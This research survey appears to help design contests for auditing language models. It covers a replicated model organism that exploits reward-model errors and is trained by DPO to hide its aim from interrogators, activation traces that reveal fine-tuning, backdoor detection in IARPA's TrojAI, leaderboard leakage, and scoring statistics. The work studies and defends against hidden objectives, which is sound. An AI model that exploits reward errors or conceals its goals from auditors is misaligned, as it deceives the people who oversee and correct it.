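Anthropic did not release its original model that exploited reward models, so outside researchers could not test their tools on it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in three stages (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

1. They trained the model on the original's invented documents about errors in reward models.
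2. They sampled six answers to each of many ordinary requests, four of them under instructions to exploit the errors. A judge model counted the errors that each answer exploited. The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, to favour the two highest-scoring answers over the two lowest.
3. An automated interrogator tried to extract confessions, and more DPO taught the model to prefer answers that hid its aim.

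The release includes the model and its training data, and the post gives the main prompts and settings, along with the results of three checks. The researchers wrote 100 prompts for each of five errors from the training data to test whether the behaviour was present, and 100 for each of five errors kept out of the second stage to test whether it generalized. DPO increased exploitation of both groups of errors. The researchers also ran 100 interrogations at each stage. After the third stage, confessions fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator knew the secret or could write the start of the model's answers.

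When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers, the model exploited the trained errors more often but the held-out errors less often than before. A team that tested only the trained errors would have missed the weaker generalization and released a model with a collection of habits as one with a hidden objective.

The replica also behaves differently from the original. Asking the original to write the user's next message revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a description of "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Both techniques essentially failed on the replica. In another test, the researchers described a new reward-model error in a news article and checked whether the model exploited it. The original, which Anthropic built on a Claude Haiku model, became 11 percentage points more selective about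 exploiting such errors over its training, while the replica, built on Llama, barely changed. The replica also skipped the original's reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether that or the different base model was responsible. A contest should treat the two as separate targets and never use a score on one as a score on the other.

The post doesn't report whether training damaged the model's ordinary abilities. Organizers should check for this because Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found such damage when they re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. On average, these models kept 85.7% of the base model's score for conversation, but scored only 46.7% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the base model's. Retraining with DPO recovered much of the loss.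 The same paper lists which checks earlier projects reported, and credits AuditBench only with measuring the planted behaviour, but Sheshadri and colleagues also looked for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following in AuditBench's models.

Taken together, these projects suggest six checks for every model organism in a contest.

| Check | Test | Problem it catches |
|---|---|---|
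| Present | Rate of the behaviour on triggering prompts, compared with the base model | A flaw too weak for anyone to find |
| Conditional | The same prompts without the trigger | A model that misbehaves everywhere |
| General | Cases left out of training | Memorized habits |
| Concealed | Automated interrogation | A model that confesses when asked |
| Capable | Tests of knowledge and conversation | A damaged model |
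| Natural | Whether a judge or a simple comparison of activations can tell it from the base model | An accidental giveaway |

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

A model can pass every behavioural check and still have its flaw written all over its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random passages of text through a fine-tuned model and the model it came from. They recorded the activations halfway through each network for the first five tokens, then averaged the difference at each position:

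δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation at token j − original activation at token j)

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but when the researchers converted δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words at the most revealing position were relevant to the training data. They also added δ to the model's activations as it generated text. With δ added, a model trained on false facts about baking started writing about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

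They gave this material to an agent built on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 model organisms, made from seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. With five questions to the model organisms, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. With no questions, it identified the subject for 82%. An agent without the material identified it for only 39%, although it could ask 50 questions.

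Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. When they removed δ from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. If real flaws arise from broad training, a tool could win a contest by detecting a signal that real flaws don't produce.

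Publishing the base model makes this worse, because it gives every entrant one of the two models needed for the subtraction. Blocking access to the base model during scoring would not help. An average difference equals the difference between two averages, so an entrant could calculate the base model's averages beforehand and include them in the entry. For a model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, that is about 41,000 numbers, or less than 100 kilobytes. Starting from a secret variant of a public model may not help either, since the agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chatbot with the raw model from before its chat training. The organizers therefore have to make the targets themselves less revealing.

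The obvious remedy is to mix unrelated text into the training data. In the same study, adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces, and when the amounts were equal, the agent mostly failed. One of the three models also learned the false facts less well.

Later work suggests this remedy is unreliable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with activation oracles, which describe activations in words. Mixing in equal amounts of unrelated data made detection substantially harder in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and left it about the same in four. Wang and colleagues recommend against mixing in chat data unless it is needed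 for another reason. In all six of their comparisons, it made the models' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the base model's, because the models picked up the style of the added data. Their models had almost no readable traces before mixing, so mixing had less to remove.

Two other approaches look better. The first plants the behaviour during the model's original post-training by altering some of the developer's data. This often produced the hardest targets in the *Lottery* study, but it requires a model whose training data are public. The second, distillation, is cheaper and trains a clean model on a flawed model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% in distilled ones. All these models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, so the figures may not hold for larger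 models with serious flaws.

Careless training can also make a flaw unrealistically hard to find. Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens, a common interpretability tool, tended to reveal more in models that had kept more of their general ability. This is only a correlation, but it means a good tool might score unfairly low on a damaged target.

These results are another reason to include several types of target, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend. Organizers should also enter the activation comparison as a baseline tool and label every target it solves as easy. Easy targets are still useful because a tool that misses them is unlikely to do better on a real flaw.

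### Why identical prompts give different answers

NIST could require exact known-answer tests because a correct implementation of a cipher always produces the same output from the same input. Language models do not always do so, even at temperature zero, a setting that should remove all randomness by making the software choose the most probable token every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, measured the effect. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

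The differences start with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding loses the 0.1 in the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may change too.

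A server can give different answers to the same request because the number of requests it handles together, called the batch size, varies. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so one person's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. Many people blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel processors for these differences, but Thinking Machines points out that repeating the same calculation on the same processor normally gives exactly the same answer.

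The company fixed this by rewriting the main calculations so that the order of addition never depends on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after some optimization, which is still easily fast enough for a contest.

The fix does not carry over from one type of processor to another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and its results suggest that using more processors makes answers less repeatable. Cooper and colleagues cite differences of up to 9% in a model's accuracy on a mathematics test across 12 such set-ups. Their own software fixes the order of addition on every processor. It gave bit-for-bit identical results on three generations of Nvidia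 hardware, but only for the linear layers, which perform most of a model's computation, so other parts could still differ.

Training is even harder to repeat. Thinking Machines notes that a widely used step in training adds numbers in whatever order the processors finish, and that one version that avoids this needs 40% more computation. Rerunning a recipe with the same seed may therefore produce different weights, so organizers cannot check a recipe by comparing hashes of the weights.

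### Replacing the exact answer with a tolerance

Some exact tests are still possible. The organizers can publish the list of tokens that the chat template should produce from a fixed question, which would have caught the problem with the date. They can also publish a few finished conversations with their correct scores, to test any scoring code that doesn't use a judge model.

Comparing the model's token choices with those of a trusted copy can test the software that runs the model. *DiFR* (2025) runs a reference implementation with the same random seed and measures how far the generated tokens depart from the reference's predictions. Harmless rounding causes only small departures. The method detected weights reduced to four bits each almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

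A test of behaviour needs a statistical tolerance. AuditBench measures each planted behaviour on 50 scenarios, with a judge model deciding whether it appears. Suppose the organizers see a behaviour in 45 of 50. The usual 95% interval for the true rate is

0.9 ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.9 ± 0.083

or roughly 82% to 98%. It would be natural to accept any rerun that falls in this range, meaning 41 to 49 scenarios. That rule would wrongly reject about one correct rerun in six, because it allows for luck in the organizers' run but not in the rerun. It would also reject a rerun in which the behaviour appeared every time. Allowing for luck in both runs gives a lower limit of

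0.9 − 1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = 0.782

The upper limit is above 100%, so the organizers should accept any rerun with at least 40 of 50.

This test is fair to correct reruns but also passes many faulty ones. A badly rebuilt model that shows the behaviour only 80% of the time would pass 58% of the time. With 500 scenarios and an original result of 450, the organizers would accept results from 432 to 468, and the same faulty model would almost never pass. Running 450 more prompts takes very little compute compared with training a 70-billion-parameter model, so there is no good reason to use only 50 scenarios.

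The calculation assumes that each run draws new scenarios. If everyone uses the same ones, correct reruns should vary less. For example, if a model always shows the behaviour in 45 of the scenarios and never in the other five, a rerun that finds it in only 40 is a clear sign that something has changed. The organizers should run the reference model on each scenario perhaps 20 times and publish the rate for each, so that anyone can see which scenarios gave different results.

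For a recipe, the known answer is a range of scores across several training runs. If the organizers' baseline recipe scores between 61 and 68 on five seeds, an entrant who runs it and gets 64 has probably installed everything correctly, and one who gets 40 should first look for a mistake in their own setup.

### Weakened versions and smaller models

An alignment contest can also copy NIST's use of deliberately weak versions, which let people study attacks that would be impractical at full strength.

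Model organisms have natural weak versions. The replica after its second stage has the same aim as the finished model but still confesses to it, so a tool that learns nothing from the second-stage model isn't ready for the finished one. Organizers can also weaken a flaw gradually by averaging the flawed model's weights with the base model's:

weights = (1 − q) × base + q × flawed

The flaw's strength ranges from none at q = 0 to full at q = 1. Wang and colleagues planted a bias about patients' ages in a medical model, which then chose the biased answer about three-quarters of the time. Reducing q to 0.8 hardly changed this rate, but at 0.6 and below it fell under their minimum. An auditing contest could use models with different values of q to find the faintest flaw that each tool detects. Defenders could likewise submit a version with half the safety training.

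A smaller model would be the easiest weak version to provide, but it may differ in kind from the full-size model. Shrinking HAWK's keys leaves the mathematics unchanged, so cryptographers can calculate how the computation an attack needs grows with key size, but nobody has a comparable formula for language models.

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that small models can stand in for large ones. They work at the AI company Martian and want the law to require leading developers to release small "analog" models, at an estimated cost of about $93,000 for one with 8 billion parameters. They cite an experiment in which researchers disabled a backdoor in a half-billion-parameter model by changing its activations. An adapted version of the change reduced how often the backdoor worked in models of 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another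 experiment, similar changes carried over from models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one of 8 billion. This is encouraging, but 8 billion parameters is still small, and the results don't support the claim that such methods transfer reliably to the largest models. The proposed analog models would also be trained on the large model's data and answers, unlike most small models that a contest could use.

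Some failures are much weaker in small models. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models on insecure code and found that the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.67). The smallest models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, showed almost none, and the largest, with 671 billion, showed the most. The trend depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and one 20-billion-parameter model went against it. The training data also matter, since Minder and colleagues worked with 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical or financial advice. Still, a recipe for preventing the misalignment that insecure code causes would appear to work on the study's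 8-billion-parameter model even if it did nothing, because that model showed almost no misalignment to begin with.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern within one model family, which removes some of the differences between developers. Six Qwen3 models were repeatedly trained on their own answers to harmful requests, produced with the word "Excellent" as a cue. The change in misalignment rose steadily with model size, from slightly below zero at 0.6 billion parameters to its highest value at 32 billion.

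The best training methods from Chen and colleagues' AI agents mostly kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times as large. Results probably carry over best when the small model already shows the failure being studied and the large one is not much bigger. Before the contest, organizers can measure the failure in each base model, and they should drop any model that doesn't show it.

The organizers should choose at least one model family that comes in several sizes, to see whether results get stronger or weaker as models grow. They also need an unrelated family, because Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the hardest targets. A model with public training data, such as OLMo, would let them plant flaws during the original post-training. For the finalists, it would be worth paying for at least one open-weight model with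 more than 200 billion parameters.

Entrants should state the range of model sizes their claim covers. If an attacker breaks a method on a small model within that range, the claim is false. If the small model is outside the range, the organizers should publish the result as a lead and use some of their own computing budget to try the attack at full size.

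## The evaluation harness

An evaluation harness is the software, hardware and rules used to run submissions and score them. The rules set what an entry may read, how long it may run and the penalty for a crash. Two organizers with the same entries and target models could name different winners if their harnesses differ.

The most thoroughly documented harness for detecting planted flaws belongs to TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Research teams wrote detectors for backdoored models, and NIST tested the detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, covers the harness and the problems NIST had with it.

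### One entry's path through TrojAI

1. The team packs its detector into a container, a single file that holds the program and all the software it needs. NIST provides a working example to copy.
2. The detector must accept a fixed set of command-line arguments. According to NIST's *Submission*, the first four rounds had only four, which told the detector where to find the model and some example inputs, and where to write its result and temporary files. By Round 10 there were 12.
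3. The team shares the file with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's computer checks for new files every few minutes, because security policy forbids incoming connections.
4. On a trial server with a few public models and a short time limit, the team can find out whether its container starts and writes a readable answer.
5. The evaluation server copies the container into a virtual machine with no network connection and runs it once for each model in the sequestered set.
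6. For each model, the detector writes one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the model has a backdoor.
7. NIST suppresses everything else the detector prints, since a program could otherwise print out the secret data.
8. NIST posts the score on a public leaderboard, along with the running time and any errors. The team can try again about 12 hours later.

The harness could leak the test answers in at least one way. NIST sent each team a table of its detector's correct detections and false alarms at 101 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A team could have cheated by submitting a detector that gave each model a number calculated from its file, without checking for backdoors. The table would have shown which numbers belonged to backdoored models, and the team could have built those answers into its next entry.

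Honest teams could also gradually fit their detectors to the secret models by keeping whatever changes raised the score. NIST therefore kept another holdout set and ran detectors on it much less often. An auditing contest would need this even more, because a tool's list of suspected behaviours and quotations reveals far more about a target than a single probability does. Organizers should return only the score until the round ends.

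### Why NIST refused take-home tests

NIST kept the test models instead of sending them to the teams and asking for answers. Sending them would have been easier for researchers, whose code often works only when its author is there to run it. Reese and colleagues give two reasons for not doing so. People could have solved the problem by hand, when the programme wanted automatic detectors. They could also have learned how a backdoor worked by looking at a model's inputs and outputs, a method the programme had ruled out.

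From Round 9, containers also needed a "configure" mode, in which the detector retrained itself on models that NIST supplied. Teams could skip the software checks and still run their detectors on the secret models, but those results were unofficial. Official results required the full interface, including retraining, so that people other than the detector's authors could adapt it to new models after the round ended.

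Each container also had to list its adjustable settings and their permitted ranges so that NIST could vary them. In wider sensitivity tests, NIST found that many detectors still worked well when the model architecture or source dataset changed, but were extremely sensitive to other details, such as the learning rate or number of passes used to train the models they examined.

An alignment contest should copy the retraining mode, in which the organizers retrain what an entrant submits. AuditBench's sparse autoencoder, for example, works only with Llama 3.3 70B, so an entrant who relies on a sparse autoencoder should submit the code that trains it. The organizers could then find out how much work it takes to move the tool to a new base model.

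### A newer rulebook

TrojAI's detectors worked alone, but many auditing tools call a language model, and those that reach it through an outside service can't run on a machine with no network. Under NIST's (2026) plan for the GenAI Text Challenge, a contest in producing and detecting AI-written text, the network is off by default, but approved systems may contact model services on a published list. The harness provides the access keys when the program starts, and the program may not store or log them. Anyone who tries to get around the isolation faces disqualification.

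Teams that build generators or detectors submit a Docker container that reads one file from a read-only /input folder and writes one file to /output. They also submit the build scripts, a list of dependencies, a system description, instructions and an estimate of the computing power needed. An invalid output file counts as a failed submission. That is a harsh penalty for a formatting mistake, but teams had a five-week dry run before the first scored phase.

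Under the plan, a text generator is also ineligible if it merely forwards its input to an unmodified model, and NIST runs unmodified models itself as baselines. In an auditing contest, the same rule would stop an entrant from winning with plain chat and the best available model.

The determinism rule is harder to copy. It requires identical inputs to produce identical outputs "if applicable", with all sampling settings fixed. Outside model services often cannot guarantee this, because a server's answer can depend on how many other requests it is handling. Setting the temperature to zero is also a poor solution. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples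 the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the test cannot reduce it. Organizers should leave the temperature at its normal value and run each test several times.

NIST also reserves the right never to release the GenAI test data. TrojAI's organizers announced at the end of the first round that they would publish both secret sets, which let outsiders check the scores. An alignment contest should also publish its secret sets after each round and build new targets for the next.

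### Scoring a probability

TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss. If a detector gives a model probability p of having a backdoor, its loss is

−ln(p) if the model has one, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean.

The score is the average over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, or 0.693. NIST counted a missing answer, such as one caused by a crash, as 0.5. This rule is fair because one crash does not ruin a good entry and a reasonably good detector gains nothing by skipping hard models. Organizers should still publish the number of missing answers, since a developer would want to know if a tool often fails to finish.

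The pass mark for the first round of TrojAI was 0.3465, half the score a detector would get by always answering 0.5. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of about 71% every time would score 0.3465. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five containers that had passed on the test set, with their results on the 100 holdout models.

| Entry | Cross-entropy loss | 95% interval | ROC-AUC |
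|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, 24 July | 0.225 | ±0.098 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, 27 July | 0.233 | ±0.083 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | ±0.117 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | ±0.123 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ±0.127 | 0.895 |

Three of the five stayed under the mark, and NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set. The evidence for individual teams is weaker, because only IceTorch's entries are clearly under the mark. The other three intervals include it.

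Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes severely. Giving a clean model a 0.999 probability of being backdoored results in a loss of 6.9, as much as ten missing answers. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values. NIST eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure instead. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, so it depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

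That change rewarded better detection, but it stopped rewarding the meaningful probabilities a developer needs when checking a single model. A detector that gave every clean model 0.98 and every backdoored one 0.99 would have a perfect ROC-AUC, but a developer who saw only a score of 0.98 would learn nothing from it. The Brier score is a better main measure for an auditing contest because it rewards accurate probabilities and limits the penalty for any single mistake to 1. ROC-AUC could appear beside it to show whether a low-ranked tool detects flaws well but reports inaccurate probabilities.

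### What TrojAI's organizers learned

Over the whole programme, NIST's team built 19,264 models for its rounds, about half of them with backdoors. Another 28,235 were left over, either because they were not accurate enough or because the team had made more than it needed. Organizers should therefore budget for many more models than they will use.

Only 194 of the 19,264 came from the large language model rounds. With only 12 test models in the April 2024 round, the top four teams all got a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. Every backdoor in that round had to work more than 95% of the time. Researchers then ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely, and the worst were about the level of guessing. In an earlier round on answering questions about a text, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who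 can try a trigger many times may accept an unreliable backdoor, so a contest should include some.

In their chapter on lessons learned, Reese and colleagues call secret testing with containers crucial because it let them test detectors on types of triggers and models the teams had never seen. They also say detectors easily overfitted to the training models or the peculiarities of a round. NIST responded by releasing fewer training models over time, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

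Combining detectors also helped, and in the two rounds that one group studied, combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from any single team. Organizers can test combinations with little extra work if they save every entry's answer for every model. A prize for the entry that most improves the combination would encourage unusual methods.

### Clean models that look guilty

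False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. A classifier may learn an accidental shortcut, such as recognizing cows by the grass behind them, which someone could discover and exploit much like a backdoor. The programme's analysts call this a natural vulnerability.

To look for such models, analysts at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory took each team's best entry and counted how many teams misjudged each clean model. They called a clean model a "candidate" for natural vulnerability if at least half the teams misjudged it. Candidates made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and between 1% and 3% in the other three. Over all twelve rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, were candidates.

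The candidates had often received heavier training against deliberately misleading inputs than other clean models. In Round 5, half of the 36 candidates were trained on the same grocery review dataset, one of 11 in use. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings caused no problems.

A follow-up study tested whether clean models had natural vulnerabilities as strong as planted triggers. The analysts searched for small patches that would make a model misread traffic signs. When they excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, no patch of the same form as the real triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. The analysts concluded that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the programme's scores.

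This is good evidence that planted triggers are stronger than accidental ones, but it doesn't explain the false alarms. The study used models from Round 11, where only one of the 108 clean models was a candidate. Searching the 36 candidates from Round 5 would have been more informative, although harder because those models process text.

### What counts as a flaw

A detector can only raise a false alarm if the contest includes clean models, and AuditBench has none. Adding the untouched base model would not be enough, because a detector could then get a perfect score by identifying which models had received extra training. The clean models need the same amount and style of extra training as the flawed ones, but on harmless material.

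The definition of the flaw must also exclude ordinary mistakes. Reese and colleagues point out that when a model consistently misreads one category, it can be hard to tell whether the model has a backdoor or is just badly trained. They therefore tried to make every model accurate and resistant to misleading inputs. They also often put triggers where these should have no effect, so that models would learn the intended rule instead of reacting to any odd patch.

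An alignment contest could define the planted flaw by comparing each target with its clean twin. For example, a behaviour might count as the flaw only if it appears on at least half of the triggering prompts in the target and at most 5% of them in the twin. This would exclude behaviours that both models share.

That leaves real faults that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the base model's existing quirks, and they acknowledge that this complicates the rules for winning. They also checked three of their retrained models and found that these sometimes invented facts, such as their parameter counts, or went off topic. A tool that reports such a fault is correct, and penalizing it would encourage entrants to ignore real problems. Organizers could run the tool's prompts on both models and record any confirmed fault separately, without changing the score.

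### Charging for false alarms

AuditBench does not penalize the wrong guesses in a list of ten. The agent is instructed to finish with close to the maximum number of plausible candidates and to keep the less likely ones. This makes sense for comparing tools on models that all have flaws, but the same agent could falsely report ten flaws in a clean model without losing a point.

Giving less credit for answers further down the list doesn't solve this, because a late guess still can't hurt. A direct charge would. Suppose a correct behaviour earns one point and each wrong one costs a quarter of a point. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth making only if

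p − (1 − p)/4 > 0, which means p > 20%.

A tool that lists ten of AuditBench's 14 public behaviours without examining the model would lose about 1.6 points on average per flawed model and 2.5 points on every clean one. A tool that names only the correct behaviour would gain one point. Organizers can raise the penalty for false alarms if investigating them is expensive.

The proportion of clean models in the test also affects how often a tool's alarms are correct. Suppose a tool flags 90% of flawed models and 7% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 93% of its alarms are correct. If only one model in a hundred is flawed, as might be true in practice, about 11% are correct. A half-and-half test is efficient for comparing tools, but organizers should publish the rates of missed flaws and false alarms separately, so that developers can work out how likely an alarm is to be correct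 for their own models.

### When a language model is the judge

Comparing a probability with the truth is simple arithmetic. Deciding whether "flatters people in authority" matches "defers to users even when they're wrong" requires judgment, and AuditBench leaves such decisions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judge models make two kinds of mistake, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for them. A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers it accepts. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a tool's true success rate is θ, the judge will on average report

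raw score = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (raw score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the main example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. A tool that never succeeds would get a raw score of 30%. Tools with true success rates of 20% and 60% would score 42% and 66%, so the gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 24.

People have to label a sample of answers to measure q₁ and q₀. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, about 200 labelled answers were enough to make the 95% interval narrower than ten points, assuming a very large number of judged answers. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a few right and a few wrong answers first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two.

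A lenient judge is more likely to wrongly accept a prediction when the list is long. If a judge has a 2% chance of accepting any one wrong prediction, and its mistakes are independent, it has an 18% chance of accepting at least one in a list of ten wrong predictions. A penalty for wrong guesses would help here too, because it would discourage long lists.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring the judge once and applying the same correction to every entry can rank entries wrongly, because a judge may grade one model's answers less accurately than another's. The paper measures a judge's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, where q₀ and q₁ are the judge's accuracy on incorrect and correct answers. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen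 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, so low that it may have been guessing. In one biology comparison, a shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

Auditing tools also write in different styles, so organizers need human labels for each serious contender. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model with its uncertainty, and using the same correction across models only where their J values are similar. Even then, a small remaining bias can decide a near tie. Human graders should therefore check every answer that could change who wins a prize, and take over from the judge wherever J is close to zero. They should also read the winning reports in full, because entrants will have tried to write whatever persuades the judge.

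Organizers can avoid much of the work of scoring by having tools choose from a list of, say, 200 possible behaviours, so that a computer can score the answers exactly. But the list gives tools a hint, so this format tests recognition more than discovery. Finalists could also complete an open-ended section scored by human judges.

### How many models are enough?

AuditBench runs each tool 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 896 runs. If a tool succeeds in half of them, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of

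1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 896) = 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points either way. This assumes that each run is a separate piece of evidence, which is wrong. The 56 models share only 14 behaviours, and some are much easier to find than others.

A contest is supposed to predict how a tool will do on flaws it has not met, so the behaviour is the right unit. The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to comparisons of language models, shows how much precision this costs:

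design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per behaviour, 64, and ρ measures how similar the results are within a behaviour. When ρ is 0, runs on the same behaviour are no more alike than any others, and when ρ is 1, they all succeed or all fail. Dividing 896 by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would provide as much information.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | 95% interval |
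|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 896 | ±3.3 points |
| 0.1 | 7.3 | 123 | ±8.8 points |
| 0.3 | 19.9 | 45 | ±14.6 points |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | 28 | ±18.7 points |
| 1 | 64 | 14 | ±26.2 points |

Given the large differences between behaviours, a value of 0.3 or more seems plausible, so the correct interval would be at least four times as wide as the simple one. Miller found a similar problem in a real reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

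Even the wider intervals are too narrow with so few behaviours. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this kind of correction, and says that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed for a 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard error bars fail on small, grouped test sets and favours a Bayesian model of the groups.

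More runs on the same models would help very little. In one of Miller's examples, the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, and asking each question K times multiplies the variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Going from four runs per question to 16 reduces the variance by only a quarter. Asking four times as many questions, with four runs each, takes the same number of runs and reduces the variance by three-quarters. For AuditBench, using 50 behaviours instead of 14, with ρ still at 0.3, would shrink the interval from ±14.6 points to about ±7.7.

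Organizers can also gain precision without building anything by comparing tools on each behaviour separately and averaging the differences. Hard behaviours tend to be hard for every tool, so much of the variation cancels out. If two tools each have an interval of ±14.6 points and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the difference between them is also ±14.6, compared with ±20.6 if the organizers ignored the pairing. AuditBench's best tool beat plain chat by 22.5 points, which would exceed the 14.6-point margin, but a five-point lead would not.

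Competition entries often score so closely that their order may be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. The rules should therefore specify, before the contest opens, how large a lead an entry needs to win outright and how the prize will be divided if no entry has one.
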